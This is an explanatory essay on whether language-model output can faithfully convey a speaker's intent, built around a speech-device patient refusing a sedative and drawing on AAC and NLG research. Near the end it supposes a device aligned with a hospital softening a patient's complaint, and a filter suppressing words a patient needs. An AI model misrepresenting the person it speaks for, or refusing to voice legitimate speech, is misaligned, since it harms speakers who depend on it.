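# Can Generated Text Be Guaranteed to Say What the Speaker Meant?

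## What does it mean for generated text to be faithful to a speaker?

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that turns information, such as a table, a long document or a few typed words, into readable text. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces the research back to the 1950s. The earliest systems used hand-written rules and templates. Much of the field now uses large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its successors.

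Much generated text is sent on someone's behalf. A company might send a letter that a model drafted, or a person who cannot speak might use a device that builds a sentence from a few words. Here, the speaker is the person or organisation the system writes for, and the intent is the message the speaker wants the reader or listener to receive. Whether anyone can guarantee that the text conveys the intent depends on what "faithful" means and what kind of guarantee is offered.

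### From intent to understanding

Take a hospital patient who uses a speech-generating device. The patient means: "Do not give me the sedative unless my sister agrees." Four things lie between that thought and what the nurse does about it:

intent → input → text → the listener's understanding

The input is what the patient enters, which on such a device may be only a few keywords. The language model turns the input into text, the device speaks the text aloud, and the nurse interprets it. Meaning can be lost or changed at every step. The patient may enter too little, the model may write something that the input does not support, and the nurse may mishear.

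Faithfulness to the input concerns only the middle arrow, while faithfulness to the intent covers the first two, so a system can be faithful to the input without being faithful to the intent. Suppose the patient enters "sedative", "no" and "sister", and the device says "Do not give my sister the sedative," which is not what the patient meant. The sentence uses every keyword and contradicts none of them, so someone who compared it with the input would find nothing wrong.

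The research literature often conflates faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the speaker's intent. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of errors in language models, describes faithfulness as following the user's "intentions and constraints". But its formula counts a failure when the output breaks at least one instruction in the query, which tests the output against the input. The reason for conflating them is practical, since anyone can compare the input with the text, but only the speaker has access to the intent.

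Human interpreters work under a similar division. *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2025), from the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), requires an interpreter to render every message "without adding, omitting, or substituting", so that the other parties know precisely what each speaker said. *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice* (2025) splits the job into understanding the message fully in the source language and then keeping its essential elements in the conversion. An interpreter who misunderstands the message can still convert that understanding perfectly, giving the listener a fluent account of the wrong message.

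Small changes to a sentence can do damage. The table shows what the nurse should do in response to the patient's sentence and to three slightly different versions of it.

| What the nurse hears | Sister agrees | Sister refuses | Sister cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not give me the sedative unless my sister agrees. | May give it | Withhold | Withhold |
| Do not give me the sedative **if** my sister agrees. | Withhold | Free to give it | Free to give it |
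| Do give me the sedative unless my sister does **not** agree. | Give it | Withhold | Depends on the listener |
| Do not give me the sedative. | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

Changing "unless" to "if" reverses the sister's role, so that her consent now blocks the drug. Moving "not" into the second half of the sentence turns a refusal with an exception into a request with an exception. The difference matters when the sister does not answer the phone. On a strict reading, she has not agreed and the nurse should wait, but many listeners take "does not agree" to mean "objects" and would give the drug. Dropping the condition leaves a clear, grammatical refusal from which the nurse cannot tell that the sister had a say.

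One-word changes of this kind do happen. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians to comment on summaries that a model had written from patients' notes. One physician reported that a cardiology note called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, "severe", while the summary called it moderate. (The article's own discussion speaks of substituting "severe" for "moderate", which taken literally is the opposite change.)

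### How a language model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

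To produce a text, the system picks one token from the list of probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats. Every step conditions on the speaker's input, which shifts the probabilities, often very strongly, but does not determine the result.

Suppose the device has generated "Do not give me the sedative" and the model assigns these invented probabilities to the next token: 0.90 for "unless", 0.06 for a full stop, 0.02 for "if" and 0.02 for everything else. If the system samples in proportion to these probabilities, the sentence will end there in about six runs out of a hundred, without the speaker's condition. Always choosing the most likely token would prevent this error, but it would not help where the model ranks the wrong word first, and the ranking reflects patterns in the training text as well as the input. Li and colleagues attribute unfaithful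 text partly to sampling itself. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of words, so there are always many unlikely ones, and sampling occasionally picks one of them.

No step in this loop compares the finished sentence with the input. Developers can add such a comparison or remove tokens from the list before the model chooses one (constrained decoding), but the basic procedure does not represent a message separately from its wording.

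### The older pipeline

Earlier systems did have such a place. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, describe the classical design as a series of separate decisions, which the patient's sentence can illustrate. Content determination settles what to communicate, here a refusal of the sedative with the sister's agreement as the exception. Document structuring puts the pieces in order. Lexicalisation picks words and constructions, such as "unless" over "except if". Another step decides how to refer to people and things, here "my sister" and not her name. Aggregation decides whether to use one sentence or two. Realisation, the last stage, applies the grammar, placing "not" after "do" and adding the "s" to "agrees".

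A speaker benefits because the message exists as a formal structure before it is put into words. An engineer can read that structure and, if "unless" comes out as "if", find the rule responsible. The structure also records which part of the message a negation applies to, and the grammar places "not" accordingly.

The pipeline still leaves a gap between input and intent. Ehud Reiter's *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* allows the starting point to be "an intention to be satisfied", but somebody has to encode that intention for the machine, which makes it an input in the chain above. Van Miltenburg and Lin add that any system can depart from the truth when it interprets its input or selects from it.

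Language models make all of these decisions in one step. This improves fluency and range, since nobody has to write rules for each new subject, but it removes the intermediate message, which was the obvious place to check. Van Miltenburg and Lin still rate rule-based and template-based systems as the most reliable choice for text that goes out without human review, because these systems do not make things up. They say that rule-based text tends to be correct but not always fluent, that neural text tends to be fluent but not always correct, and that it is unclear how to guarantee text that is both fluent and fully factual.

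### Nothing added, nothing required left out

Li and colleagues call an output unfaithful if any span of it lacks support in the input. They separate errors that contradict the input from additions that the input neither supports nor contradicts. The definition is useful, but it does not count omissions as errors, so a device that produces no output would be perfectly faithful by this standard.

Later work supplies the other side. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, counts an omission as a failure of faithfulness when the task calls for a complete rendering of the input. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, give the fullest version. They treat the input as a set of claims C, short statements that a checker can verify one by one, and extract a second set C′ from the output. Two measurements then compare the sets:

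- precision = the share of claims in the output that the input supports
- recall = the share of claims in the input that the output expresses

When a task must preserve every claim, as in rewriting a text, the output must make exactly the speaker's claims (C′ = C), so precision and recall must both be 100 per cent. When a task involves selection, as in summarising, the output may omit claims but may not add any (C′ ⊆ C). If a patient enters six claims and the device voices five of them and adds one of its own, precision and recall are both five sixths.

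Generated text is faithful if it adds nothing that the input does not support and omits nothing that the task requires. What must be kept depends on the task. A summary that leaves out a patient's bunions may be a better summary, whereas someone speaking through a device has usually entered very little and needs all of it. Court interpreters must also keep everything, since the rules published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (1996) require them to conserve every element of information in the original.

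Evidence suggests that omissions deserve at least as much attention as false information. In the comments that Kahl and colleagues collected on 147 summaries, physicians noted missing information 46 times and made-up or erroneous information five times. The physicians chose what to comment on, so these counts are not a full audit, and the tool used a GPT-4 model from March 2023 that could handle only 8,192 tokens at once. The true imbalance could be larger, because a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one.

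The two conditions overlap, because leaving out part of a message can add a claim the speaker never made. If the device says "Do not give me the sedative" and omits the exception for when the sister agrees, it refuses the drug in a case where the patient did not. Whether a claim-by-claim check detects this addition depends on how it divides the input. If it keeps the refusal and its exception together as one claim, the output fails both conditions. If it splits them into "the patient refuses the sedative" and "the sister's agreement matters", the output gets a perfect precision score and the check misses the unauthorised refusal. He and colleagues warn that very small claims often lack the context a checker needs, and splitting a conditional statement is a clear example.

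### Faithful is not the same as true

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, give an example from medicine. A table lists a patient's diagnosis as pneumonia and his treatment as "antibiotics". A model writes that the patient "is given amoxicillin". Doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, so the sentence may well be true, but it is unfaithful because the table does not name the drug.

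*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness in answers to questions. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific claim that is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness. The researchers had language models grade 900 answers that a person had already labelled for factual correctness. For most pairings of grader and answering model, the grades agreed more with the person's labels when the instructions asked about correctness instead of faithfulness.

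For a speaker, faithfulness is usually the right test of the two. People have a right to say things that are mistaken, and a device that silently corrects them no longer speaks for them. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, a draft companion to its standards, tells interpreters to convey even remarks that seem irrelevant or rude. Besides, the patient's sentence about the sedative is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so a fact-checker could not grade it or any of its three distortions.

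### Three strengths of guarantee

"Guaranteed" can mean quite different things. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) classifies these meanings for robots and self-driving cars, and the same classification applies to text. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds.

**A good average on a test set** is the weakest guarantee. Developers run the system on n examples and report the mean of f, or a score such as precision. The result is evidence about those examples, and about others to the extent that they are similar. Averages over claims can also make a system look more faithful than it is. If each of a hundred outputs makes twenty claims and gets one wrong, precision is 95 per cent even though none of the outputs is faithful.

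**A bound on the failure rate**, meaning a proof that failures stay below a stated fraction, is stronger. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to obtain one for text. Their method breaks an output into claims, scores each for reliability and deletes those below a cutoff. To set the cutoff for a failure rate of 10 per cent, one could take 99 examples in which people have marked the unsupported claims, find the lowest cutoff that would have removed all of those claims from each example, sort the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the 90th. If a new example comes from the same source, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list, so the chosen cutoff will remove all its unsupported claims with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

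That figure is an average over everyone who uses the system and over every set of examples that could have been used to calibrate it. It isn't guaranteed for any particular patient, and it can fail to hold if the patient's messages differ in kind from the calibration set. A stricter version gives both the fraction of failures and the confidence that this particular calibration achieves it. That confidence matters when samples are small. Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split 50 examples per dataset into halves for calibration and testing, and found that the success rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

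The bound also covers only additions, not omissions. On short biographies written by GPT-4, the method raised the share of outputs free of false claims from under a third to about 80 per cent by deleting around half of the claims. In the patient's case, the deleted half might include the mention of the sister. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to bound omissions, so that a summary keeps at least a chosen share of the important sentences with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds for sentences copied whole from the source, but not if a language model rewrites them to read better.

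**A proof for every output** is the strongest guarantee. It shows that f(x) = 0 for all x. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) treats a bound on the probability of failure as the fallback when such a proof can't be obtained. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, as a 100 per cent guarantee under stated assumptions, but adds that existing methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier models behave.

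Such proofs are available for text when the specification is an exact test of the output. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, call such a yes-or-no test a hard constraint. For example, a program can ensure that every output contains the words "sedative", "unless" and "sister". The sentence "Give me the sedative unless my sister agrees" satisfies this constraint.

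## Why treat faithfulness as a safety property?

A nurse who hears "Give me the sedative unless my sister agrees" may give a drug that the patient was trying to refuse. The sentence is grammatical, contains all three required words and comes from the patient's own device. Whether the error is a safety failure or just poor writing depends on what happens after the device speaks.

### How a wrong sentence becomes a harm

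The argument for calling it a safety failure has four steps. The first is attribution, meaning that listeners take the words to be the speaker's own. Pease and Griffiths, in *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships*, draw on augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which develops aids for people who cannot rely on natural speech. They observe that conversation depends on a shared understanding that each participant is the author of what they contribute. The nurse likewise assumes that the patient is the author of what the device says, and cannot hear which words the patient chose and which the model supplied.

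People also act on what they hear. The Association for Behavior Analysis International's *Statement on Facilitated Communication, 1995* concerns a discredited method of helping disabled people to type. It lists, among the method's harms, decisions about medical treatment, living arrangements and personal relationships that people made without verifying that the messages expressed the disabled person's own wishes.

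The speaker often cannot catch an error in generated text. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, point out that a literate user can check the text, but schools do not consistently teach AAC users to read and write. Errors can also go uncaught when a company sends ten thousand letters overnight, because its staff are able to check the letters but do not read them.

Finally, mistakes are harder to notice in fluent text. *Trustworthy Natural Language Generation with Communicative Goals* (Das, 2022) includes a Wikipedia fact box about Frank Lino, with his date and place of birth and a picture labelled "FBI surveillance photo". A model given this box wrote that Lino "is an American criminal defense attorney". The sentence also gave his correct date and place of birth, which makes the invented profession easier to believe.

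The argument is weaker when one of these steps is missing. A student who rereads an edited essay before handing it in can catch a changed claim, and an error in a birthday rhyme is harmless. Faithfulness is a safety matter to the degree that others will act on the text and the speaker cannot check it first.

### Message before style

Much research on controllable generation concerns qualities such as tone or topic. *RSA-Control* (2025), for example, steers a model by simulating a speaker who picks words so that listeners will perceive a chosen attribute, such as low toxicity. The sentence "Please give me the sedative unless my sister agrees" is polite, on topic and non-toxic, so it would pass every control of this kind, even if the speaker meant "only if my sister agrees."

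People who have a device speak for them want to get something across. They can mostly do that in a clumsy tone, but even a perfect tone doesn't help if the message is wrong. Listeners can also notice an odd tone, but the nurse can't tell that a condition has been reversed.

The ranking has an exception, because tone is sometimes part of the message. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, report that AAC users want to express individuality and personal identity as well as needs. If a patient enters a furious refusal and the device says "I'd rather not, if that's all right", the change in style also changes the message, because the nurse may think the refusal is negotiable.

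### What "safety" means in program verification

Computer scientists who prove things about programs use "safety" in a narrower sense. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as a set of such runs. (A run that finishes repeats its last state forever.) Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation β can repair:

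σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σ[..i]β ∉ P

Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls that beginning a bad prefix. A liveness property, by contrast, requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, and it can still happen however long the run has gone on without it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

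For generated text, the first state can hold the input, and each later state can hold the text generated so far. Added claims then fit the definition of safety fairly well. Suppose the patient entered nothing about pain and the device says, "I am in severe pain." The nurse has then heard an unsupported claim, and nothing the device says afterwards can change that.

It is hard to say when a claim has been made. The model can still finish "Do not give me the sedative if my sister" with "has not agreed", which is what the patient meant, even though the fragment looks like the start of the wrong sentence. Even a full stop doesn't settle the question, because "Do not give me the sedative. My sister can overrule that" is faithful as a whole, although its first sentence alone refuses too much. A rule that judged each sentence separately would be easy to apply but would reject this text. Schneider's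 *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the same trade-off in computer security, where enforcing a stricter policy than the intended one may also block acceptable runs.

The requirement not to omit claims looks more like a liveness property. However long the device has talked without mentioning the sister, it could mention her next, so no unfinished text is a bad prefix. Adding a deadline can turn such a requirement into a safety property. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is. The natural deadline for a text is its end, which gives the rule "do not finish before mentioning the sister's consent". A device that never stopped talking would satisfy that rule, so the developer also needs to cap the text's length. Every omission then shows up in a finite stretch of text,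 though only at the end, whereas an addition can show up as soon as the device makes it.

The difference affects enforcement. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties, though not all of them. Stopping the device prevents an added claim but doesn't help with an omission, since cutting the patient's sentence short may itself remove the exception. Schneider also notes that ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, even if the policy allows no runs at all. The equivalent for text is a device that never speaks, which is no help to a patient who has no other way to speak.

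The definition does not cover the speaker's intent. Two patients could enter the same three keywords and get the same sentence, even though only one of them meant it. The recorded runs would be identical, so a monitor that checks only the record could not pass one and stop the other. Faithfulness to intent therefore cannot be a safety property in the technical sense unless something in the record reveals the intent, although faithfulness to the input can be one, provided that there is a length limit and an agreed way to decide what a text claims.

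### The most demanding case

All four steps of the argument apply to AAC. According to Griffiths and colleagues, talking through a device takes orders of magnitude longer than speaking, and users often compensate by keeping their turns to one or two words. Short inputs leave more for a model to fill in, and the conversation may have moved on by the time a user has typed a correction. Weinberg, Valencia and colleagues (2025) note in *I, Robot?* that generic auto-complete often misses the nuance of personal identity and so needs significant editing, which is especially burdensome for people who rely on it for everyday communication.

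Zisk and Niemeijer add that language models produce statistically likely text, but AAC users often want to say unlikely things. They expect language models to help mainly fully literate people with significant motor disabilities, who may find it easier to check a sentence than to type it. The users who most need a guarantee are therefore those who cannot check the text themselves.

An unfaithful sentence can also do damage beyond the conversation. Zisk and Niemeijer write that AAC users already face the assumption that they are not the source of their own communication. If people know that a device invents content, they have a new reason to doubt what its user did say. People may soon depend on such systems for more of their dealings with others. Beneteau (2026) interviewed nine adults who use speech-generating devices to inform the design of AI agents that imitate a person in meetings.

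Authorship (who produced the message) and faithfulness (whether it matches what the speaker meant) are different questions. Someone who picks a suggested sentence because it says exactly what they mean has sent a faithful message, even though they did not compose it. Pease and Griffiths report that users are often willing to give up some authorship for speed when time is short. AAC has a painful history with questions of authorship.

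### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person, who points to letters on a keyboard or letter board. People who had never spoken seemed to produce meaningful sentences and even long reports, but controlled tests showed that the facilitators were writing the messages. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) describes a test in which researchers played separate questions to the two people through headphones. The typed answers matched the questions the facilitators had heard.

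Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi cite evidence that the facilitators appear to be unaware of their role. To investigate how this can happen, Wegner and colleagues asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions as randomly as they could. The students got 82 per cent of the easy ones right (such as whether a triangle has three sides), against 54 per cent of the hard ones, so their knowledge influenced answers they were trying to make random. In later experiments, participants tried to answer for another person by sensing that person's finger movements or inclinations. The other person was an actor who had not heard the questions, yet participants often credited the answers to the actor.

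*Facilitated Communication*, a 2018 position statement from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, says that nobody should use the technique and links it to false allegations of sexual abuse. Boynton was the facilitator in one such case and, in *FC's Lesser-Known Side*, recalls learning from a blind test that the facilitator had inadvertently chosen the letters.

Related methods, in which the helper holds the letter board instead of the person's hand, are now spreading. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* describes a forthcoming review that found 5,856 studies mentioning them, none of which adequately tested who was writing the messages. Defenders reply that the review excluded other kinds of evidence, such as eye-tracking, and that blind tests make the spellers anxious and more likely to fail. These objections might explain some failures, but they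 don't provide the missing evidence of authorship.

### How far the analogy holds

Griffiths and colleagues argue that a language model in a speech device can act as the facilitator does. They gave ChatGPT one side of a conversation about rain and a Friday pub crawl, and it produced friendly, plausible replies with no input from any user. They then gave it a few first-person facts, including a home town, a football club and a liking for Marvel comics, and asked it to make small talk from these. If a carer had written that profile, the device would present the carer's assumptions as the user's opinions. They describe the risk as communication without content or with "someone else's content".

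The resemblance holds when the user contributes little or nothing. In both cases, an outside source supplies the message and uses background knowledge to make it plausible, and the listener attributes it to the disabled person. The headphone test also shows why nobody can settle authorship by reading a transcript. Finding out whether the message would have been different if the person had known or wanted something different requires comparing several runs. Schneider similarly points out that information flow between parts of a program is not a property of any single run, because it depends on what happens in other possible runs.

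The analogy fails where users enter their own words and can judge the result. ASHA's statement expressly excludes typing without a facilitator's influence. Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that every device with a language model would become facilitated communication, and they distinguish users who understand and choose a message from those who do not know what the device is saying. A language model's influence is also easier to test than a facilitator's, which lay in tiny movements. Engineers can log what the user entered, run the model again with a different input or none, and see whether the message changes.

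A more basic objection is that meaning rarely has one author. AAC practitioners increasingly treat it as something conversation partners build together. Griffiths and colleagues cite a therapist who used a photograph and a series of questions to draw out a child's story. The child answered "nervous", "me" and "mom". The therapist did much to shape the story, but everyone present could tell the therapist's words from the child's, and the child could have answered differently. When a model expands "nervous" into a paragraph, the listener can no longer tell the model's contribution from the speaker's.

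### Trying to help and succeeding

AI safety researchers have a related idea called intent alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano used the term for an AI that tries to do what its user wants. The underlying worry is an AI whose aims conflict with humanity's.

A system can be intent-aligned without being faithful, or faithful without being intent-aligned, because alignment concerns what the system is trying to do and faithfulness concerns what it produces. A model trying to voice the patient's wishes may misread three keywords, while a template program can be perfectly faithful without trying to do anything. Alignment helps most when the input is unclear, because a system trying to convey the patient's meaning would have a reason to ask before speaking.

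Requiring faithfulness also puts the speaker's wishes ahead of the operator's. A hospital that runs the devices might prefer patients to be brief and agreeable. A system aligned with the hospital could then soften a patient's complaint and so misrepresent what the patient meant.

### Objections

A faithful system will pass on threats, lies and mistakes as accurately as anything else. That justifies adding other safeguards, but not letting the device alter messages. If a system will not voice something, it can refuse openly, so that the speaker knows the message has not gone out and can try another way. A silent change leaves the speaker responsible for words they did not choose. Open refusal can also do harm, especially to someone with no other voice. For example, a patient reporting an assault may need the very words that a toxicity filter suppresses.

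Others worry about misuse. Empire AI's *Controllable Language Models* describes a Cornell University project that aims to make models safer by letting users control their outputs. The same control would let a propagandist specify a false claim precisely and have it repeated in many different wordings. A guarantee of faithfulness can't prevent this, because it doesn't cover whether the message is true. Propagandists probably gain less from such a guarantee than patients do, since they can throw away bad drafts and a campaign can survive a few garbled posts. But this judgement about incentives gets weaker as campaigns become large enough to run without anyone reading the output.

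Finally, some speakers want a model to improve what they wrote. Faithfulness allows this because it requires the message to stay the same but lets the wording change. A speaker who asks for "something kind to say to my aunt" has delegated much of the message too. A speaker who has not yet decided what to say is a harder case. Griffiths and colleagues point out that children who are learning to communicate through a device may have no finished thought to express, and that polished, adult-sounding sentences could deprive them of the chance to work out what they think. The text then has no settled intent to match, and a child's acceptance of a suggestion is weak evidence that the child had one.

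### Which harms faithfulness prevents

| What goes wrong | Would faithfulness to the input prevent it? | Would faithfulness to the intent prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The device turns "unless" into "if" | Yes | Yes |
| The device misreads "sedative", "no", "sister" | Not if the keywords allow both readings | Yes |
| A carer's profile supplies an opinion the patient does not hold | Not if the profile counts as input | Yes |
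| The patient is wrong about which drug is on offer | No | No |
| The speaker lies or makes a threat | No | No |
| The nurse mishears an accurate sentence | No | No |
| The device answers without asking the patient and happens to be right | Yes, because no input supports the answer | No, because the answer matches |

If a device correctly guesses what the speaker meant without enough input to support the guess, its output matches the speaker's meaning but fails a check against the input. That check is therefore more than a substitute for asking what the speaker meant. It also stops a device from speaking for people who have not said anything, but only if the system counts as input what the speaker entered and not what a carer or conversation partner supplied.

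## What if the input does not settle what the speaker meant?

Suppose the patient enters three keywords: "sedative", "sister" and "not". At least four messages fit them:

- Do not give me the sedative unless my sister agrees.
- Do not give my sister the sedative.
- Give me the sedative, but do not tell my sister.
- The sedative did not work for my sister.

If these are the only possibilities, and patients who enter these keywords mean each of them equally often, no system can be right more than a quarter of the time. The device receives the same three words in all four cases, so its output cannot depend on which message the patient means. Always choosing the first message is right for one patient in four, and so is choosing at random. A larger model would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the messages apart.

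### The general limit

Write M for the message the speaker means and X for everything the system receives. The best a system can do with a particular input x is to express the message that speakers most often mean by it. Averaging over inputs gives the highest possible success rate:

Σₓ P(x) × maxₘ P(m | x)

The uncertainty about M that remains once the system has X is called the conditional entropy, H(M | X), and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and four equally likely messages have two. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, links this quantity to the error rate e. With K possible messages:

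H(M | X) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For four equally likely messages, the smallest e that satisfies the inequality is 0.75, which agrees with the argument above. If the situation makes the first message 70 per cent likely and each of the others 10 per cent, about 1.36 bits of uncertainty remain and the lowest possible error rate is 30 per cent. The error rate can reach zero only if H(M | X) is zero, which means every input fits just one message.

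These probabilities describe real speakers. A model can only estimate them, so an actual system will usually do worse than the limit. Raising the limit requires more information, either from the speaker or from circumstances that give clues to what the speaker means.

### Expanding abbreviations

*Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) reports that AAC users who cannot speak write about five words per minute on average. At that speed, the patient's ten-word sentence about the sedative takes about two minutes to write.

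One shortcut is to type only the first letter of each word. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2022) gave a model such abbreviations along with the conversation so far. The letters "iipitb" could stand for "it is pouring in the bay" or "it is pretty in the backyard", among other things. The model writes 128 guesses, a program discards those with the wrong initials, and the user sees the five that came up most often. The program can guarantee that the initials match, but it cannot determine which matching sentence the user meant.

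The exact sentence was among the five options 74 per cent of the time for replies to the opening line of a crowdsourced dialogue, and 48 per cent of the time for film dialogue. Accuracy was roughly twice as high with one previous turn of the conversation as with none.

When the right sentence appeared, the user saved 73 to 77 per cent of keystrokes. Cai and colleagues assumed that otherwise the user would have to type the whole sentence, making the saving negative because the keystrokes spent on the abbreviation were wasted. With these failures included, the average saving was 49 per cent for replies with context and 20 to 37 per cent for opening lines without it. They call this a very conservative estimate, since a user could often recover by spelling out a single word.

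Initials can also hide a negation. "I am not ready" and "I am now ready" both become "ianr". The 2022 scheme marked contractions by shortening "can't" to "ct" and "can" to "c". The same group's next system, SpeakFaster, dropped that rule to make abbreviations easier to learn, so "I can have the sedative" and "I can't have the sedative" share the same letters. In a more recent test, Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, kept "not" and nine other common words in full. This takes the user very little extra effort and prevents the mix-up between "not" and "now".

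*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, which added ways to recover when the right sentence does not appear. The user can spell out one of the words, or pick a sentence that is nearly right and replace the wrong word. In the worst case the user spells out everything, so they can still enter any sentence of up to ten words. In simulations with an ideal user, the system saved 66 per cent of keystrokes, compared with 48 per cent for an ordinary predictive keyboard.

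Two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who type with their eyes, then tried it. One copied scripted dialogues at 6.5 words per minute, up from 4.1 with his usual keyboard. The other reached 10.4 words per minute in test conversations, compared with 8.1 in daily life. Nineteen people without disabilities, typing by hand, gained much less. On average, they were 13 per cent faster when copying a script and 10 per cent slower when making up their own replies.

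### Expanding keywords

Keywords leave more open than initials do, because they fix neither the number of words nor their order. In *KWickChat*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write a reply from a few keywords, the recent conversation and some sentences about the user. They estimated that it would save about 71 per cent of keystrokes. No AAC users took part. Instead, a program extracted keywords from existing dialogues and entered them one by one until the model produced a sentence that matched the original.

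The test for a match was loose. For the 71 per cent figure, a sentence matched if its word error rate was at most 0.65. This rate is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the intended sentence, divided by that sentence's length. For the patient's ten-word sentence, that allows six wrong words. "Do give me the sedative unless my sister agrees" lacks only the word "not", so its error rate is 0.1 and it would pass.

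Shen and colleagues also had two people compare 400 generated sentences with the originals. For the best suggestion in each exchange, both gave a median score of 4 out of 5. This is better evidence about meaning, although it assumes that the user would always pick the best suggestion. In one of the paper's examples, the user's profile said "i like to shoot a bow" and the keywords were "remodel", "bow" and "hunting", but two of the four suggestions said that the user did not have a bow.

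Some systems let the speaker add an emotion. Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT's Devastated (2) and LLaMA's Content (2)*, asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 to write sentences from three keywords and one of 18 emotions. They specified the emotion in four forms: an English word, an emoji, numerical ratings of pleasantness, energy and control, and the same ratings in words such as "high". Crowdworkers then saw an emotion in one of these forms and chose the best fit from four sentences, one that the model had written from each form.

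People who saw the English word chose the sentence generated from it 62 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 58 per cent for LLaMA-3, against 25 per cent by chance. With emojis and GPT-4, the rate was only 30 per cent. All four sentences they chose from were supposed to express the same emotion, so a low rate does not prove that a sentence failed to express it, but some clearly did fail. For the keywords "finals", "semester" and "math", the word "anxious" produced "I feel so nervous about my math finals this semester." The emoji for the same emotion produced "I'm so happy I passed my math finals this semester!", which includes all three keywords but expresses the wrong emotion and adds an exam result that nobody entered.

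A device could try to detect the speaker's emotion instead of asking for it. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which users preferred choosing the expressive features of their speech themselves to having a system infer them from their faces.

### What context can and cannot add

The most reliable context is a sentence the speaker wrote in advance. If the patient has stored "Do not give me the sedative unless my sister agrees", a keyword can retrieve it word for word. But this works only for situations the patient foresaw.

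*SocializeChat* (2025) generates suggestions from a user's stored memories. Its developers tested it with 16 older Mandarin speakers who had speech impairments. Conversations lasted about 16 rounds on average, and participants customised suggestions about twice in each. The developers take the small number of changes as a sign that the suggestions suited the situation, but participants may instead have felt that changing them was not worth the effort.

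Lacosse and colleagues report the highest accuracy. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a recent Google model, abbreviated sentences with increasing amounts of context. For opening lines that crowdworkers wrote about photographs, the model's top five expansions included an acceptable one 73 per cent of the time, about double the rate without context. A list of the objects in the photograph helped most. On a second set of sentences, written by a language model, accuracy reached 88 per cent.

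These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Another language model judged whether an expansion meant the same as the original, whereas the 2022 study required the same words. For the 88 per cent result, the researchers also told Gemini the speaker's purpose and emotion and which object the sentence was about, the same facts a language model had used to write the original sentences. A real device would have to find out these facts itself, and Lacosse and colleagues acknowledge that reading a user's emotional state in real time is a major challenge. Even with this help, the list contained no acceptable sentence about one time in eight.

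Context also makes it harder to say something unexpected. If the nurse has just asked whether the visiting sister is feeling anxious too, "Do not give my sister the sedative" becomes the likelier reading, and a patient who has gone back to discussing their own treatment gets the wrong sentence. Similarly, when Cai and colleagues' model got every word right except a name, it tended to substitute a more common name.

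### Asking the speaker

The speaker has to supply the rest of the information. A device can offer several candidates, ask a question, or show a finished sentence and wait for approval.

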